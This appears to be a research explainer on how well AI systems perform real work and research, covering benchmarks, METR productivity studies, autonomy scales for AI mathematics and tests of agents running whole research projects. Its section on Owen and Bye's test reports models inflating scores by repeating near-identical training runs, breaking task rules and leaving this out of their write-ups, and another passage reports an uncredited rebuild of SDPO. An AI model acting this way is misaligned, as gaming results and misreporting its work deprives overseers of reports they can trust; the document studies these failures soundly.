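Newer models haven't closed the gap. In Mercor's results, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 98.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 bug reports with automatic tests. It scored 54.6% on FrontierCode, which requires changes good enough to accept by maintainers' standards. Some of the difference may come from harder problems rather than the stricter standard. Fable 5, which was available by July, had already scored 53.5% on FrontierCode, so the score rose by only 1.1 points during a few months of rapid progress elsewhere.

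METR's best-known experiment, in early 2025, timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened it by 20%. People's impressions of how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence. One plausible reason for the slowdown is that these developers knew a lot about their projects that wasn't written down, so they could often make a change faster than they could explain it to a model and correct the result.

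METR repeated the experiment with more people and newer tools, and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took about 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect.

These estimates are probably too low, though. Many developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment tended to miss the tasks where AI helped most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but that this design could no longer measure by how much. The 19% slowdown is a sound result for early 2025, but it shouldn't be used as an estimate for today.

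### Missing skill or missing context?

AI systems often work with little or no access to a company's files, and a capable new employee would also do badly under those conditions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models performed worse on GDPval when given less context, which suggests that some failures in real offices come from missing information.

Some tasks in the revised APEX-Agents test depend on a preference that appears only in an email or another file, such as whether the firm uses the mean or the median in its valuations. The instructions tell models that such information may exist. Bennett and colleagues found that Kimi K3 searched the messages on only about 15% of its runs, but its success rate on a task rose by 29.7% when it did. Claude Fable 5.1 searched much more often and gained 24.3%.

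So the models could often do the task once they had the missing fact. But failing to look for it after being told it might be there is also a lack of skill. A good consultant asks what the client wants before building the spreadsheet. Looking for missing information should be trainable, since a program can record whether the model found the right email. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra already asks questions when the answer could change the result.

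Models are also inconsistent. Some found the relevant message in one run and never looked for it in the next. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, completing 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts. That is more than the roughly 22% expected if every task had a 68.6% chance of success, the best model's average. Success must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, and a firm that learned which ones could hand them over with some confidence.

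Firms can also change work to make it easier to check. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses a test of 516 support tasks at simulated businesses, including a hotel and an insurer. A run passes only if the company's records end up exactly as they should. This makes customer service checkable, but a correct decision fails if the agent enters it in a nonstandard way. The test also doesn't measure whether the customer was satisfied. As Brown points out, a completed refund doesn't prove that refunding was the right choice.

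In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic required the agent to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and the shop lost money in far fewer weeks. Newer models and better tools probably helped too. But a simple procedure can prevent a mistake that would otherwise take good judgement to avoid, which is why human companies also have procedures.

Broader evidence also supports optimism. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, who judged AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found steady improvement across many kinds of work rather than sudden jumps in a few. If progress depended only on automatic checks, we would expect it to be much more concentrated. Training on rubrics and expert-written tasks may be helping, or general ability may carry over further than it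 did in the small models that researchers have studied.

But the new scores don't all reflect general ability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on the public GDPval tasks but 75.8% on an extended test, for which Mercor wrote 132 new tasks in the same style. The new tasks may be harder. The model may also have had practice with tasks very like the public ones. A company's own work will usually be even less familiar to the model than the new tasks.

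Even with access to company data and good procedures, an agent can miss facts that nobody wrote down. It can search every email in the company and not learn that the Brazilian distributor is about to retire, because the head of sales never put it in writing. Someone has to ask her, and she has to be willing to answer. The company could turn parts of the decision into checkable tasks, such as looking up import duties or testing demand with a small online shop. The directors would get better information for less money, but they would still have to agree on what they want and wait years to find out whether they were right.

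## Is the AI a co-pilot or an autonomous scientist?

An AI system can be a co-pilot in one part of a project and work alone in another. We can describe its role better than either label does by asking who chose the problem, who planned the work, who carried it out, who checked it, and who is responsible if it is wrong.

### Published scales of autonomy

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose giving each AI-assisted result a letter for the AI's share of the mathematics and a number for the result's importance. They borrowed the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

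| Letter | Who produced the core mathematics |
|---|---|
| H | People, with minor help from AI, such as a literature search or a routine proof |
| C | People and AI, both in an essential way |
| A | AI, without any essential human intervention |

The scale runs from 0, for a result suitable as a student exercise, to 4, for a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most published research is a 2, and a 3 is good enough for one of the top five journals.

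In early 2026 the team knew of no autonomous result close to a 3. The unit-distance disproof from May would probably be an A3, since Tim Gowers said he would have recommended it to one of those five journals.

An A rating doesn't cover the choice of problem. The team's own highest-rated autonomous result, an A2, is a calculation of "eigenweights", which are constants that arise in arithmetic geometry. People asked the agent Aletheia three questions, one for each family of cases, and it answered them correctly. The questions came from earlier work by three mathematicians, and a person wrote the paper, although *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the entire research process as "completed entirely independently by Aletheia".

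The letter C also doesn't show how people and the AI divided the work. People usually set the strategy and leave the details to the AI, but in one of the team's C2 papers, Aletheia suggested the overall approach and several key lemmas, and two mathematicians turned them into a rigorous proof. For this reason, Feng and colleagues also publish "human-AI interaction cards", which list in order what the people asked and what the AI contributed.

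Other scales have different top levels. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and AI researchers, a person at the highest level still brings an idea and outlines a plan, and the agent then runs experiments for hours or days. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model for mathematics, the AI must also identify research objectives to reach the highest level. The same agent could therefore be at the top of the first scale and a step below the top of the second.

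The ZGCM-1 team also rated the autonomy of the AI it used, and gave higher levels for operational tasks than for design tasks. The scale in *AutoResearch AI* (2026) comes closest to the five questions because it separates workflow control, execution, authority to validate results, and responsibility.

### The five questions applied to four cases

| Question | Unit-distance disproof | Riemann hypothesis | Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs | Chalmers yeast system |
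|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Erdős posed it, and OpenAI included it in a test | Riemann posed it, and Alpöge took it up with Claude | Scientists | Scientists chose the subject, and software proposed the hypotheses |
| Who planned the work? | The model | Alpöge and Claude, in unclear proportions | Co-Scientist ranked the drugs, and oncologists picked five | Language-model agents, with a safety check by a person |
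| Who carried it out? | The model | Alpöge and Claude, in unclear proportions | People in a laboratory | Robots, with some help from people |
| Who checked it? | Outside mathematicians | A proof-checking program | People, using tests on cells | Software analysed the robots' measurements, and researchers reported the results |
| Who answers for it? | OpenAI | Alpöge and Anthropic | The scientists who published it | The scientists who published it |

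People did some of the work in each of these cases. The unit-distance model worked out the proof with very little help, so "autonomous" is a fair description of that stage. But it was people who decided that the problem was interesting, and the public had good reason to believe the result only after mathematicians had checked it.

The yeast system covered more stages of research, because its software also chose among hypotheses and its robots did most of the laboratory work. But its scientific goal was much more modest, and despite its high autonomy, it found only that arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast.

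Co-Scientist is closest to a co-pilot. Xu and colleagues classify it as software that makes proposals, and record the laboratory follow-up separately. They recommend assessing the people and machines in a project together, because a platform's name can hide who set the objectives and who confirmed the results.

King uses the term "AI Scientist" for a system that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses. By this definition, writing a research paper or making scientifically valuable predictions doesn't necessarily make an AI a scientist. The definition allows different degrees of autonomy, so the five questions are still needed.

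### Can an agent do a whole project?

Three tests from 2026 give better evidence on this question than a single success can. All three are in AI research, where an agent can run experiments on computers without a wet lab.

An earlier approach was to submit AI-written papers to conferences. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which thinks of ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. This result is hard to interpret, partly because the developers had submitted three papers and because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

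In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of a paper that had been written but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. That paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

The team did this with two papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other on how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differs from what it was prepared for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments.

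The authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

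The agents' research judgement was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors', but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the nine-page limit.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents also gave too much weight to one outside AI reviewer that was more lenient.

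If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their judgement as a reward in training. This test can't show that they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

The experiment has other limits. It covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't limited to one model. The team plans to test newer models.

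### Inventing a method and choosing experiments

The agents in Epoch AI's test had a clearer target. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

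GPT-5.6 Sol's method initially appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from breaking the task's rules, Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from lucky scores. Suppose a method has no effect, but its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its own extra runs out of its write-up entirely.

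Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant reward hacking. Their agents gave up attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. One possible reason for the difference is that Owen and Bye's agents had a score to beat and could raise their own score by repeating runs. The models or the instructions could also explain it.

AI did much better in the third test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. The problem was fixed in advance, and a separate agent wrote all the code so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the result. Twenty-four human experts worked on the eight tasks under the same arrangement, with at least two on each task.

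Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt. If the expert needed 40 hours on a chip to reach a certain score, the model would need about 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model could need anywhere from about nine to 35 hours. The model's runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

By this measure, the best models have doubled their efficiency at reaching a given result about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have kept improving at the older, slower rate.

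### Why the three results don't conflict

| Test | What people supplied | What the AI had to do | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | Choose an approach, run the experiments and write a paper | A leading conference |
| Owen and Bye | A goal and a way to score it | Invent, program and test a method | A published method that worked |
| Sherburn | A problem and an agent to write the code | Choose experiments and interpret them | The best of a few experts |

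The AI did best where people had already made most of the open-ended decisions. In Sherburn's test, the model never had to assess whether the problem mattered or whether the work was good enough to publish. This fits AI's results on other tasks with a fixed measure of success. For example, Prime Intellect gives agents a small language model and asks them to train it to a set level of error in as few steps as possible. The result is easy to score and to improve gradually.

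The standards of comparison were also very different. SDPO was selected after its discovery because it was successful, and most human researchers given the same task would probably fail to match it too. Sherburn's experts were the people who had worked on those tasks. A model can beat such experts and still fall well short of a method like SDPO.

Opus 5.5 might do better than its predecessors on a whole project, but it was in neither of the other two tests, and its result on fixed problems isn't enough to tell. Two newer models tried Owen and Bye's task after training on data that probably included the SDPO paper. They still didn't match SDPO, so inventing the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

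### Can AI tell a good idea from a bad one?

Choosing a problem has proved harder to automate than choosing an experiment. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's research designs and questions with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The team had kept only pairs on which people had strong and fairly consistent opinions, so these should have been among the easier choices.

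*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compared AI proposals with research published later. Models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which matched the broad directions of 2026 research well but its specific approaches badly. The benchmark measures how well AI predicts what researchers will do, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would get a low score.

In the largest study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and extracted each one's research question. Twenty-six language models proposed hypotheses without seeing the preprint authors' own. Those authors then each rated five AI hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to pursue them. The study had 6,749 participants and produced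 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The team then asked AI judges to rate the same hypotheses. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The scientists gave weak ideas very low marks, while the AI judges rated almost everything as fairly good. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores hardly helped.

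AI judges also favored AI hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty, compared with 4.36 for the authors' own hypotheses. DeepSeek-R1's averages were 7.30 and 6.20. The scientists' ratings did not support this preference.

The models rarely proposed that an expected effect doesn't exist. Scientists did so in only 0.8% of papers, but in about nine out of ten of those papers, no model proposed an absent effect. A laboratory that relied on the models' suggestions might never test some of the beliefs most worth doubting.

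These findings matter for Co-Scientist and Robin, which rely on language models to compare ideas in pairs. The AI judges did better at such comparisons than at giving scores, but they agreed with the scientists only 53% to 61% of the time. Rewording the question could also change their answers.

The AI models used as judges in this study are now fairly old. The scientists' opinions are also an imperfect standard, because scientists preferred ideas similar to their own, and more senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI ideas regardless of how the ideas were rated. An experiment might show that the AI judge was right and the scientist wrong. The study found that these models didn't share experts' judgement, but it can't tell us how often either would have picked the better project.

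### Credit, prizes and unpublished work

A scientific paper needs someone who can correct it, explain it and credit earlier work. Feng and colleagues therefore list only people as authors, even when Aletheia has done enough for co-authorship by the usual standards. They point out that a formal proof can guarantee that a theorem is correct, but not that the paper credits the right people.

Detailed records can help to divide the credit. Yin (2026) gives an example from physics in *A Human–AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior*. The theorem is about a row of tiny magnets, each of which affects its nearest and next-nearest neighbours. It turns any such row into a simpler one in which magnets affect only their nearest neighbours and an outside field acts on them.

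A 1990 paper argued that this direct conversion was impossible for magnets that can point anywhere in three dimensions, because the order of their rotations matters. The AI avoided the problem by describing each magnet's direction relative to the one before it. It also noticed that the proof worked for a much wider class of forces. Yin then realised that the forces could vary along the row without changing the proof. The later paper credits these steps separately and refers to a timestamped transcript of the conversation.

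The same issue arises with the million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, hasn't decided whether to award it for the proof by Alpöge and Claude. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a decision before late 2028 is very unlikely. If the proof is accepted by then, the institute will still have to decide whose work it was.

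Dividing credit for a proof can be difficult even without AI. In 2010 the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded Grigori Perelman its prize for proving the Poincaré conjecture. He turned it down and said that Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had built on, had contributed just as much.

The most serious complaints are that an AI result may depend on unpublished human work, as in Mario Rodríguez Mestre's complaint about the viral enzyme system ART. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute because the company holds the training records and the scientist holds the unpublished notes.

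Feng and colleagues describe a related danger, "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without giving credit. Aletheia solved four Erdős problems whose solutions turned out to be in the literature already. The team checked the logs and found no sign that Aletheia had copied those solutions directly, but the logs don't record everything the model learned in training.

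Owen and Bye found a clearer case. GPT-6 Astra got the best score on their task by partly rebuilding SDPO, an existing method. It had searched the supplied code for "SDPO", but its write-up didn't mention the name or say that the method was based on earlier work. The researchers could recognise SDPO because it was public. If the idea had come from an unpublished draft, they would probably have thought the model had invented it.

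### Should people stay in charge?

The practical case for keeping people in charge is that agents still need human help. OpenAI's researchers used agents more at every stage of their work between January and August 2026, but rarely for high-level planning, according to the company's internal data. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). An agent that works alone is also risky if it overstates its findings, as both models did in Owen and Bye's main test.

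King, who wants to automate science, thinks people are still stronger in physical and practical understanding, in telling important questions from merely tractable ones, and in moral responsibility. A better model could overtake people at choosing questions, but it still couldn't compensate a patient or lose its job for ignoring a warning.

The opposing argument is that people's share of the work is shrinking quickly. The technology news site The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, people now make only a single-digit percentage of the "directional decisions" in work with Claude. If that is true, agents already do much more than carry out detailed instructions.

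However, the percentage counts decisions but doesn't measure how much each one mattered. If an agent makes 95 choices about which experiment to run next, and a person makes five, including which disease to study, the person may have more influence on the outcome. Anthropic also has an interest in presenting Claude as capable, because it sells Claude.

Better evidence comes from Bao and colleagues, who trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. It predicted their preferences up to 27% better than the leading AI judges, and matched their ratings more closely than human reviewers matched one another's. So at least part of what people call scientific taste can be learned from examples, and AI judges that do poorly without this training may improve with it.

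An AI that learns scientists' taste also learns its faults. The scientists in the study cared more about whether a hypothesis was probable than whether it was new, especially in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive. An AI trained on their preferences could become very good at choosing safe projects but miss surprising ones.

People can also remain formally in charge after they have lost real control. Suppose an agent produces 200 drug reports a week and a scientist has time to read only ten properly. If she approves all 200, she is responsible for all of them but has made an informed decision about only ten. To stay in control, she would have to approve fewer reports or have a reliable way to check the rest.

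Lean provides such a check for mathematical proofs. A mathematician can read the statement, let Lean check the proof, and reasonably take responsibility for the result even if no person has read the whole proof. A scientist who recommends a drug for testing in patients has no equivalent check, so she needs to understand much more of the work before she takes responsibility for it.
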